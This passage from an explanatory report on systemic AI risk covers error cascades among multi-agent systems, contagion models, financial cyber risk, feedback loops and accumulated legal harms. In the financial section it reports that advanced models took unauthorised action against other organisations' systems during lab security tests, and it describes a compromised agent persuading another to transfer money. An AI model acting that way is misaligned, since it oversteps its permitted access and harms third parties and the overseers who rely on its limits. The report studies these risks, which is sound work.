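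The chains were also short, and each agent passed its answer to only one other. At each step, roughly 48 percent of the wrong claims remained wrong, including some that became less wrong and some that became worse. If that is the chance that an error survives a handover, an error in a simple chain has an R of about 0.48 and tends to die out. If every agent sent its answer to three others, R would be about 1.4, even if the agents corrected errors just as well. This is only a rough illustration, since a weakened error may do less harm further on, but it shows why results from chains don't carry over directly to large networks.

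### One wrong agent or one wrong source

The researchers in that study mostly tracked errors that the models made on their own. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted errors instead, which makes it easier to distinguish a cascade from a common shock. They used questions that require facts from several documents and changed a concrete detail, such as a name, a date or a quantity. In one condition they put the false detail in material that all the agents shared, and in the other they gave it to a single agent.

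They did this with three sizes of the Qwen language model in six arrangements:

- a sequence, in which each agent builds on the last;
- parallel voting;
- a debate;
- a hierarchy;
- a limited number of feedback rounds;
- a mesh, in which agents exchange messages across the group.

Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when all the agents received the false detail, but by about 2 to 4 points when only one did. The smaller drop measures contagion, because the error had to spread from one agent to the others to affect the final answer. In these systems, a common shock reduced accuracy several times as much as contagion did.

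The largest of the three models was the most accurate in every arrangement before the researchers interfered, but it still lost 21 to 33 percentage points when the shared material was wrong. The size of the drop also depended on the arrangement. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38 to 8 percent in the mesh but only from 34 to 28 percent with feedback rounds.

Both experiments fit the explanation that an agent can correct another agent's mistake if it has its own source of correct information, such as the original question, an accurate document or different knowledge from training. If the shared document is wrong, several agents can check each other's work carefully and still agree on a false answer.

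Yu and colleagues also tried to predict which errors would spread. They measured how strongly each agent reacted to false input, then combined these measurements according to which agents passed messages to which. The predictions ranked the situations well. Their correlation with the measured effects averaged 0.84, against 0.47 for a method that ignored the steps in between. They were less accurate about the size of each effect. Developers can thus learn something about a cascade by testing single agents, but only if they also know how the agents are connected.

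The experiments have limits that matter for finance or hospitals. All the agents in the second study ran on models from one family, and their accuracy was low even without planted errors. Both studies ended in a written answer, which a later agent can still revise. Later agents can do less to correct a mistake once an earlier one has sent a payment or deleted a database.

### A model of contagion among AI agents

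Nagaraj and Lee use a theoretical model to ask what would happen if thousands of agents could take such actions. They chose the model's numbers to illustrate how the mechanisms work instead of estimating them from real markets, so the numbers are not forecasts.

The first result concerns agents that share a model. Suppose each agent loses 0.15 units per period on average to ordinary mishaps of its own. In 3 percent of periods the shared model also fails, and every agent loses 1 more unit. The expected loss per agent is 0.15 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.18. Supervisors care more about bad periods, so Nagaraj and Lee look at the average loss in the worst 5 percent of periods. With very many agents, the ordinary mishaps average out to 0.15 per agent in every period. The shared model fails in three-fifths of the worst periods, which adds 0.6 and brings the average loss per agent in those periods to 0.75.

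Adding agents doesn't reduce this figure, which was 0.752 in a simulation with 2,048 agents. If the agents had no shared source of failure, the loss in the worst periods would fall towards 0.15 as their number grew. The result follows almost directly from the assumption that the shared fault affects every agent, so its usefulness depends on how much real agents that share a model fail together.

The second result concerns contagion. Each agent has an average number of connections, and a failure passes along each connection with a certain probability. The product of the two is R, which Nagaraj and Lee call the branching ratio. If R is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one agent stays small, however large the network is. If R is above 1, it may reach a large share S of all agents, where

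S = 1 − e^(−RS)

In the equation, an agent escapes only if none of its connections passes on the failure. When a share S of the agents has failed, an average of RS connections would pass the failure to any given agent, and the chance that none does is e^(−RS). An outbreak that takes hold reaches 31 percent of agents at R = 1.2 and about 80 percent at R = 2, where about one outbreak in five dies out early.

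Segmentation divides the network into parts that can't infect each other. The table shows how much of the network an outbreak reaches at R = 2. The middle column gives Nagaraj and Lee's figures, and the last column applies their rule to an attacker who starts outbreaks in four segments at once, or in all of them if there are fewer than four.

| Number of segments | Outbreak starts in one segment | Attacker starts in up to four segments |
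|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 40% | 80% |
| 4 | 20% | 80% |
| 8 | 10% | 40% |
| 16 | 5% | 20% |

Segmentation works well against an accident that begins in one place. It works less well against an attacker with the resources to start in many places, and it does nothing against a fault in a shared model, because the fault is already present in every segment. The modelled network also has random connections, whereas real financial networks have a few institutions with very many links, so the place where an outbreak starts would matter more in a real network.

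### Persuasion and imitation

Failures can also spread between agents through messages in ordinary language. An intruder who controls one agent might use it to send another a request to transfer money, along with a plausible reason. The second agent acts with its own valid permissions, and its software has no flaw that a security team could repair.

Nagaraj and Lee add persuasion between agents to the technical links. If technical links alone give an R of 0.8, the system is below the threshold of 1. If persuasion adds 0.4, R becomes 1.2, and an outbreak can reach 31 percent of the agents. An inspector who examined only the technical links would have called the network safe. Dividing the technical network isn't enough to contain an outbreak if agents can still write to each other across the divisions and persuasion alone has an R above 1.

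The sum of 1.2 depends on the assumption that an agent talked into a harmful act then spreads the technical fault as well as the persuasive message. If it can pass on only the message, the larger of the two numbers, 0.8 and 0.4, determines whether the outbreak grows, and the outbreak would stay small. Nagaraj and Lee recommend that supervisors use the sum because it gives an earlier warning.

Nagaraj and Lee also show that agents with entirely different models could suffer losses together if they imitated each other more in a crisis than in calm times. Changing the models would not help, because imitation is the only thing the agents have in common. Nobody has yet tested whether agents copy each other more under stress, but Nagaraj and Lee cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models played a trading game originally designed for finance professionals. The models followed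 their own information in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 percent for people, so they copied others less. They copied more when the researchers told them to maximise profit, as a trading firm presumably would.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, raises a related concern. In one scenario, AI agents trading electricity in a smart grid follow each other into the same trades and make prices swing. Darius and colleagues developed their scenarios from existing research and did not measure how likely any of them is.

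### What financial authorities fear and what has happened

The authorities' most urgent warnings concern cyberattacks. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up after the 2008 crisis, watches for financial risks that cross borders. In the *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026), sent on 31 August 2026, its chair Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, warned about frontier AI (the most advanced models) and about a possible disorderly fall in markets.

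He called the cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the financial system (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). He also asked financial firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". He ranked cyber risk first because AI changes the speed, scale and economics of an attack, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*. He told the G20 that these risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). He also warned that G20 countries lack systems to manage the deployment of advanced models (The Express Tribune, 2026, *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says*).

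The scenario in the letter need not be a cascade. If a flaw in widely used software lets an attacker into fifty banks, the banks suffer a common shock. If the attacker uses AI to break into them through fifty different flaws, the same attacker causes all the failures, but the banks share no weakness and the failures don't spread from one bank to another. A cascade would begin only if the affected banks' missed payments, or panic among their customers, then brought down others.

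The second possibility has become more realistic, as Yong (2026) explains in *When machines attack*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements. Frontier models can find serious vulnerabilities, write programs that exploit them and carry out attacks with many steps without human help. Attackers therefore need less expertise, time and money, so they can start in more places at once, which weakens the protection from segmentation.

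Defenders can use the same AI abilities to find flaws, notice intrusions and respond to them sooner, opportunities that Yong calls significant. But they also have to install the repairs. Martin cites a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that organisations face more operational risk if they can't keep up with a faster cycle of updates. Hurrying is also risky, because a bad update that every bank installs on the same night would itself be a common shock.

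Martin reports that advanced models took unauthorised action against other organisations' systems during security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. These incidents show that a model can leave a test and reach a third party. They don't show failure spreading from one bank to another, and the letter asks firms to prepare for that kind of disruption without reporting that it has occurred. The Flash Crash did spread between markets within minutes, but it involved older technology, and prices recovered within the hour. There is therefore good evidence that automated systems can set off a cascade and that AI agents can cross from one organisation into another, but a financial cascade caused by AI agents remains a forecast.

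The incentive problem that Schwarcz compared to an overgrazed pasture gives some reason to take the forecast seriously. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, firms whose failures can spread to one another spend too little on preventing this, and the firms whose failures would spread furthest underspend the most.

### Spread beyond the value chain

Under the EU's AI Act, a systemic risk must be able to spread "across the value chain". In the earlier example of accounting software that stores passwords insecurely, each company had the flaw from the day it bought the software, and none got it from another company. Although such a flaw might be described as spreading, it is closer to a common shock than to a cascade.

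A cascade can follow links unrelated to who supplied the model. In 2010, the mutual fund company, the high-frequency traders and the people selling shares were connected because they traded in the same or related markets, not because they supplied each other. A provider can find out which firms license its model, but it can hardly know which other firms would fail if those customers stopped paying their bills.

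The Act covers some harm outside the value chain, since the Code of Practice's mandatory list of risks includes large cyberattacks, whose victims need not be anyone's customers. The Code also mentions chain reactions and conflict between AI systems, and a provider that took these mentions seriously could examine how its agents behave with agents from other companies.

A provider that tests groups of its own agents would still see only part of the network. Suppose that two providers each run such tests and find that each failure causes an average of 0.7 others within the group. Both could report that failures stay contained, with an expected total of about 3.3, including the first. If the agents then start to trade with the other provider's agents, and each failure causes another 0.5 failures on that side, the average number of failures that each one causes (R) rises to 1.2. Because R is now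 above 1, failures can keep spreading. Both reports were accurate when the providers wrote them, but the additional failures come from the interaction between the two groups and can't be attributed to either provider's model alone.

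## Feedback loops between AI systems and society

A feedback loop is a process whose output changes its later input. If software predicts crime in one district and the police send more patrols there, the patrols will find more crime, and the software will learn from their records. A loop can form around a single system if people act on its decisions and the results return to it as data, whereas a cascade needs a second system to fail.

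### Reinforcing and damping loops

In a reinforcing loop, a deviation leads to a further deviation in the same direction, while in a damping loop it leads to a correction. If each round changes a deviation by a fraction k of its current size, then after n rounds it is (1 + k)^n times its original size. Over ten rounds, the deviation grows to 2.6 times its original size if k is 0.1 and shrinks to about a third if k is −0.1.

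Navigation apps often create damping loops. When an app sends drivers to a quick road, the added traffic slows it, and the app then recommends another. The twenty lenders in the earlier example created a reinforcing loop, because their credit cuts caused defaults, which then justified lower credit scores.

An auditor who tests a model on fixed data can't measure k, because the model's predictions can't change data that already exist. Two police departments could use the same model and get the same test result, yet one might deploy its patrols in a way that reinforces the model's errors and the other in a way that corrects them. The test may also make a biased model look good. If patrols have mostly visited one district, most recorded crimes in the test data come from there, and a model that predicts crime there appears accurate.

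Finding k requires following the system over time, varying its decisions in an experiment, or simulating the model together with its surroundings. *FairSense* (2025) uses simulation, and predictive policing is one of its cases.

### Two districts with equal crime

Ensign and colleagues worked out the mathematics of the police example in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). Two districts might have the same amount of crime, but 60 recorded crimes in District A and 40 in District B. Each day the department sends one patrol to a district chosen at random, with probability proportional to its recorded crimes. If the patrol finds a crime, the department adds it to the records.

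The next recorded crime has a 60 percent chance of coming from A, which would make A's share 61/101, and a 40 percent chance of coming from B, which would make A's share 60/101. A's expected share is 0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 0.6, the same as at the start. The false impression that A has more crime therefore persists on average, however long the department collects data.

In any one city, A's share fluctuates and then settles. With 60 and 40 records at the start, its final share will probably be between 50 and 70 percent. With only 6 and 4, it could easily be anywhere from 30 to 86 percent, so a few early records can have a lasting effect on where the police go.

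The result is worse if the department always sends its patrol to the district with more recorded crime, because all new records then come from A. After 100 more recorded crimes, the split is 160 to 40, which gives A 80 percent of the total. After 900 more instead of 100, A has 96 percent. Its share keeps moving towards 100 percent, although the districts are equally safe.

Small real differences in crime can also lead to very uneven patrols. Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 11 percent of its days in one district and on 10 percent in another. A split in proportion to actual crime would be about 52 to 48, but Ensign and colleagues showed that allocating patrols in proportion to recorded crime eventually sends almost all of them to one district. This happens only over the very long run. By a rough calculation, the quieter district's records would have to grow about a thousandfold before the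 ratio between the two districts' records doubled. Patrols would concentrate much sooner if a department always sent them to the district with more recorded crime, or if it discarded old records.

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data and leaving the software unchanged. The department leaves some of the crimes its patrols discover out of the data, and leaves out a larger share where patrols were more likely to go. For example, if A gets 60 percent of the patrols and B gets 40 percent, the department could keep 40 percent of the crimes found in A and 60 percent of those found in B. If the two areas have equal crime, they then add equal numbers of new records (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.4 × 0.6), and the split of patrols moves towards 50 to 50.

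Crime reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on patrols, but they don't eliminate it, and they can introduce their own bias. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which the software predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported less, regardless of the actual crime rate.

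### Evidence from three US cities

Lum and Isaac first drew wide attention to the problem in 2016 with a simulation based on drug crimes in Oakland, California. In the simulation, policing software repeatedly sent police to minority and low-income neighbourhoods.

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive software with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers to places with high recorded crime. Both methods had similar feedback loops. Over the 300 days, the predictive software was more accurate and, on average, less biased, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some cases the bias was towards White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what earlier studies had found.

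A randomised trial in Los Angeles found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when software chose the hot spots and days when human analysts did. This is good evidence that the software did not make arrests more biased on the days it was used. The trial can't rule out a feedback loop, because the software and the analysts probably drew on the same accumulated records. The case for a runaway loop in policing therefore rests mainly on mathematics and simulation, and the loop's direction can depend on the city, as the Baltimore example shows.

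### Models that learn from other models

Language models learn largely from text on the web, and other language models now write much of that text. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) named the possible result model collapse. A model first loses information about rare events, and its successors eventually produce a narrow range of outputs that hardly resembles the original data.

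*RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the cause with a die. Suppose you roll a fair die ten times and never get a 2, which happens about 16 percent of the time. If you build a new die whose odds match those ten rolls, it can never show a 2, and neither can any die you build from its rolls. Each generation may lose another number, and lost numbers can't come back, so in the end only one remains.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with a small language model and Wikipedia articles. They trained each generation on text generated by the one before and measured its perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting real text. The first model's perplexity was 34. When later generations were trained without any of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original text in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

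Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers usually keep their old data. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. The models got worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when the researchers added it to all the earlier data.

They also proved a version of this for simple linear models. If new data replace the old, the error after n generations is n times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, generation i adds only 1/i² as much error, because its data are a shrinking part of the total. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times the original. If each generation uses more synthetic data but discards the old, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit.

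Likewise, in the police example, a department that keeps all its records ends up with a lasting but stable split between districts. If it used only its latest hundred records, those would eventually all come from one district, even with equal crime and proportional patrols.

### What happens in practice

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24 percent of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for the errors of AI detectors. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 a year over the previous two years. AI text is more common on newer pages. In a July 2026 crawl, Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* found signs of AI authorship in 35 percent of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release.

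This is closer to accumulation than to replacement, since the older human text still exists. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of them contradictory. One definition counts any increase in error as collapse, while another requires the error to grow without limit, so two teams could disagree about whether the same model had collapsed. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the catastrophic predictions mostly depend on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all real data after each round. But they took the loss of rare data seriously, partly because it could especially affect marginalised groups.

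Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* and found that the effect of synthetic text depends on its kind. When a third of the training data consisted of web pages that a model had rephrased, training reached the same performance five to ten times faster with large amounts of data. Newly generated "textbooks" did worse, and mixtures containing them showed patterns that the theory of model collapse predicts. The experiment covered only one round of training on synthetic data, so it can't show what happens after several.

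The theory is also unsettled. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that models can avoid collapse under standard assumptions even if the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but it also constructs cases where those assumptions fail and collapse comes arbitrarily fast. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) builds on an earlier result called strong model collapse, in which even a small proportion of synthetic data eventually stops a model from improving as its training data grow. A general breakdown of future models looks unlikely as long as developers keep and select good data. A gradual loss of unusual facts, dialects and opinions is more plausible, and it could easily go unnoticed in average test scores.

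A loop can also form without any training. Many chatbots search for documents before they answer, and *RAG Collapse* reports that answers become less varied when the model itself wrote those documents.

### Whether people write and think more alike

The clearest evidence that AI makes people's writing more uniform comes from the petition website Change.org. In October 2023 it gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to an AI writing tool, eleven weeks before giving it to users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compared trends in the two groups. Access to the tool made petitions about 50 percent longer and, on a measure of similarity in meaning, 23 percent more similar to each other. Independent raters thought the petitions were better written, but the petitions did not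 attract more signatures or comments.

This design supports a causal claim because Australians had similar trends before the tool arrived. But everyone used one tool with the same hidden instructions, which may have made the petitions more alike than a mix of chatbots would have.

Smaller experiments also suggest that using AI makes people's work more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises one by Doshi and Hauser, in which ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more similar to each other. In another experiment it summarises, people using a language model felt more productive while their ideas converged. It also describes an analysis of 880,000 texts that found more uniform and less complex writing but little change in the core content. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cautions that most earlier studies compared purely human text with purely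 AI-written text, which provides little evidence about people who edit a model's draft.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-written or AI-assisted websites were 33 percent more similar in meaning to one another than other sites were. The sampled websites were also more alike overall in months with more AI text. The study found no significant evidence that writing styles had converged or that factual errors had become more common, although 83 percent of the Americans surveyed believed that individual styles were disappearing. The link between AI text and similarity in meaning is a correlation, and AI text may simply be most common on the kinds of site that already resembled each other.

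Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that language models also standardise reasoning. The writing studies cannot support this claim, because a person who accepts a chatbot's wording may still think differently without it. The studies also do not establish a complete feedback loop, in which more uniform text makes later models more uniform and those models narrow people's writing further.

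### Feeds and political attitudes

Field experiments only partly support the claim by Hacker and colleagues that recommender systems designed to maximise engagement create echo chambers, which may erode public debate. In the suspected reinforcing loop, a user clicks on an angry political post, the system shows more of them, and the user becomes angrier and clicks again.

Two of the largest experiments took place on Meta's platforms around the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political polarisation did not change significantly. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded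 sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut the content that about 23,000 users saw from like-minded sources by roughly a third. They found no measurable effect on polarisation, ideological extremity or belief in false claims.

These null results are informative because the samples were large and the changes to the feeds were substantial. But Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the unchanged feed may have been less harmful than usual.

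Later experiments on X did find effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 volunteers. After ten days, those shown fewer hostile posts felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those shown more felt about two points colder. The effect is small, but the experiment was short and targeted hostile posts instead of changing the whole feed.

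*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to observing a feedback loop. In 2023, the researchers assigned users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative opinions on some issues, but those who switched away from it did not move the other way. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after leaving the algorithmic feed. The system's output had changed its later input, the list of accounts a user follows. Neither switch significantly affected hostility between supporters of the two parties.

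All four experiments changed some individuals' feeds while everyone else's stayed the same. If politicians and publishers write angrier posts because the ranking rewards anger, both groups in an experiment see those posts, and comparing the groups won't reveal the effect. The experiments put an upper limit on estimates of the direct loop between feed and user over a few weeks or months, but they don't settle whether ranking changes politics by changing what people publish.

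### Who could observe a loop

In the police example, the software provider knows how its model works and the department (the deployer) knows where it sent its patrols, but neither knows how much crime the patrols missed. A survey asking residents in both districts whether they had been victims of crime would help, because its results don't depend on where the police went.

The EU's AI Act addresses such loops, but only for high-risk systems. Under Article 15, the provider of a system that keeps learning after its sale must remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system's performance throughout its life, and Article 26 requires deployers to monitor their own use and inform the provider of risks. These duties could reveal a loop within one department. But they may not apply to software that ranks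 districts, because the Act's list of high-risk police uses mostly concerns assessments of individual people. The duties also don't require anyone to combine data from several providers and deployers.

The systemic-risk duties for general-purpose models probably don't help, because older models can also make writing more uniform. Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-detectable form, which could help developers filter their training data. Dolezal and colleagues doubt that this will be enough, because text watermarks are easy to evade. Outsiders can measure AI text on the public web, as Visokay and colleagues did, but they can't see which pages a developer keeps for training.

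The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess their recommender systems and, under Article 40, to share data with approved researchers. But data alone may not show whether a feed changed its users or only reflected them. Finding out usually takes an experiment, and Article 40 does not give researchers the right to change a platform's ranking. Article 35 lists testing and adapting recommender systems among the measures a platform can take against a risk. A platform could therefore vary its ranking between whole regions, which would also show whether publishers adapt to it, but the Act does not specifically require such a test.

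## Small harms that add up and the erosion of rights

Accumulated harm is serious damage that results from many events, each small and often lawful. It can build up without a feedback loop to amplify it. It is hard to address through the law because a court claim usually needs an injured person who can point to a breach.

### Whose interest suffers

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) sorts harms from AI by whose interests they damage. Individual harm occurs when, for example, police stop an innocent man because face-recognition software has mistaken him for a suspect. Collective harm is the sum of such injuries to members of a group, for example all the people of colour whom the software misidentifies. Societal harm damages an interest that everyone shares. If a campaign uses personal data to manipulate voters, the election result also binds people the campaign never targeted, and they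 have no claim of their own.

Hacker and colleagues use "collective harm" for damage that exceeds the sum of individual injuries, which is close to what Smuha calls societal harm. Individual and collective harm differ in how they can be remedied. A court could in principle compensate everyone the software misidentified, but paying individual voters would not repair a manipulated election.

A right can also weaken slowly without anyone plainly breaching it. Smuha worries about officials who are accountable for decisions but can't judge the software behind them. Suppose an official has twenty minutes to review each of the software's recommendations in the first year, ten in the second and three in the fifth. A human still signs every decision, but the right to a human review protects people less each year, and it would be hard to say when anyone broke the law.

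Smuha defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, so if every step was lawful, one has to explain what made the total wrongful. In the example, the wrong is that the state promised a real review and stopped providing one. It is much harder to say who wronged whom when public opinion changes gradually.

### Do such harms escape the law?

The argument that they do has three premises:

1. People enforce their rights mainly by bringing individual claims.
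2. A claim needs an injured person, a breach of the law and a causal link between the two.
3. Some effects of AI are lawful, or too small in each case to justify a claim.

If all three are true, the total harm can be large without anyone being held accountable. Smuha also identifies practical obstacles. People often don't know that a system has harmed them, a lawsuit may cost more than they lost, and they may have consented to the practice in return for some personal benefit.

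The first premise was stronger when Smuha wrote in 2021 than it is now. The Digital Services Act and the AI Act have since given public authorities the power to act without waiting for a victim. Courts can also stop an entire system. In 2020 a Dutch court struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, after campaign groups sued. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*, no court anywhere had previously stopped a digital welfare system for violating human rights.

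Discrimination law weakens the second premise. In the 2008 *Feryn* case, a Belgian employer had said publicly that he would not hire immigrants. The EU's Court of Justice found discrimination although no rejected applicant had come forward. EU law also makes cause easier to prove, because once a claimant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant must prove there was none. A rule that looks neutral can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good reason.

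Small disadvantages can still go undetected and add up. Suppose a career has ten stages, and at each one software selects 30 percent of the men and 29 percent of equally qualified women. The women's rate is then about 97 percent of the men's. An American rule of thumb treats a ratio below 80 percent as a sign of discrimination, so no single stage would attract attention. But a woman's chance of passing all ten is 71 percent of a man's (0.967^10).

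Collective actions help when many people each lose too little to sue over, as when a pricing program overcharges five million customers by 4 euros each, or 20 million euros in total. A 2020 EU directive lets approved organisations sue for consumers as a group. If they only want to stop the practice, they don't have to prove that any individual lost money. The directive covers breaches of the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. It still requires a breach, and because it protects consumers against businesses, it would not help a parent in a dispute with the tax office.

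An impact assessment does not depend on finding a victim or a breach of the law. Under the AI Act, public bodies that use high-risk systems will have to describe which groups a system may affect, what harm it could do and how people will oversee it. Smuha wanted more than this and took environmental law as her model. Under environmental law, the public can comment on an assessment before a project goes ahead, an agency monitors the state of the environment, and people can challenge some decisions without showing that they suffered harm themselves.

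These tools leave a smaller gap than the argument suggests, but they still don't cover effects that break no law, or effects that are small at each company but large across many. In the career example, ten employers could each file an honest assessment that reports a difference of one percentage point.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The two best-known cases of automated decisions damaging rights at scale both involved public authorities and large individual losses. In the Netherlands, the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay their childcare benefits. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) dates these practices to 2004–2019 and adds that social workers removed more than 1,600 of these parents' children from their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

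By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation, and the authorities had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Awards averaged about 40,400 euros and totalled nearly 1.8 billion euros. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports on an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which found that at least 20,000 recipients were not really victims. The responsible minister rejected this finding in the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), arguing that records of letters sent and received can't show what happened to a particular parent. She also refused to repeat the assessments, so the dispute will be hard to settle.

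The algorithm was a risk model that the tax office introduced in 2013. It scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors, and adjusted itself based on experience. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that applicants without Dutch nationality got higher risk scores, which Amnesty calls racial profiling. According to a post in the AI Incident Database, officials then examined the claims with the highest scores. They could not see why the model had given a particular family a high score.

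Law and policy then set the consequences. Under the "all or nothing" approach, a parent who had made a small mistake had to repay the whole benefit. Suppose a family has childcare costs of 12,000 euros, of which the state pays 10,000 and the parents should pay 2,000. If the parents pay only 1,900, a proportionate rule would reclaim about 83 euros, but the tax office would have reclaimed all 10,000.

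*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of the Dutch House of Representatives' parliamentary inquiry, blamed all three branches of the state. Legislators had passed a rigid law without a hardship clause. The tax office acted against whole groups of parents, accepting the risk that some had done nothing wrong. Administrative courts upheld the harsh approach until October 2019. Amnesty adds that the tax office had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible.

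Accounts differ on how much the algorithm contributed. NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) attributes the whole affair to it. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports that the Dutch data protection authority found the tax office's approach, including its use of algorithms to look for fraud, unlawful and discriminatory. It also reports that a parliamentary inquiry found that algorithms played a key part. Amnesty calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal. The 2020 inquiry can't settle the matter because its remit excluded risk profiles and blacklists.

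The dates support Amnesty's view, since the harsh repayments began years before the model was introduced. Officials used the model to help choose which families to examine, and it made that choice discriminatory. But a small mistake could ruin a family because of the law and the tax office's policy. If officials had chosen families at random, the "all or nothing" approach would have ruined other families instead. If the law had required proportionate repayment, the biased selection would still have been wrong, but a family like the one in the example would have lost 83 euros.

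### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used much simpler software. From 2015 to 2019 the government compared welfare payments with people's annual income from tax records. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the software divided the annual figure by 26, as if each person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

Suppose a woman had no work for the first half of the year and rightly drew benefits, then earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the second half. The software would spread her income evenly over the year, at 1,000 dollars a fortnight, including the thirteen fortnights in which she earned nothing, and calculate that she had been overpaid. The government then expected people like her to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

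In 2021 Australia's Federal Court said the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars in debts from about 433,000 people. It had collected about 751 million of this from about 381,000 of them. The government agreed to repay that money, cancel the remaining debts and pay 112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another 475 million.

The fault lay almost entirely in policy. Any clerk could have divided by 26, and officials chose to treat the result as proof of a debt. A royal commission found in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal and that government lawyers had raised doubts before it began. Automation increased the scale, from about 20,000 reviews a year when staff did the checking to about 20,000 a week.

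Robodebt also shows that individual claims can succeed without stopping the harm. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, the tribunal did not publish the rulings, and the scheme continued for two more years. It ended after a 2019 Federal Court test case in which the government conceded that the debt was invalid.

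Both cases show that courts and ministries can overlook even large, unlawful harm for years. Smaller effects are probably even harder to notice, because they leave no ruined families to go to an ombudsman or a newspaper. But in both countries a single authority broke the law and many victims lost thousands, so neither case is evidence that lawful, scattered effects add up to serious harm, or that several providers can cause damage when each has met its duties.

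### Discrimination, false information and environmental damage

Hacker and colleagues tested the EU's two digital laws against three kinds of harm that can accumulate. The table shows how each law treats them.

| Harm | Digital Services Act | AI Act's rules on systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Yes, on very large platforms and search engines | Yes according to Hacker and colleagues, but only if the most advanced models increase the risk |
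| False information from models | Yes, if it appears on such a service and threatens, for example, elections or personal rights | Doubtful, because newer models make fewer errors |
| Environmental damage | Arguable, through its effects on health and fundamental rights | Yes according to Hacker and colleagues, because the most advanced models use the most resources |

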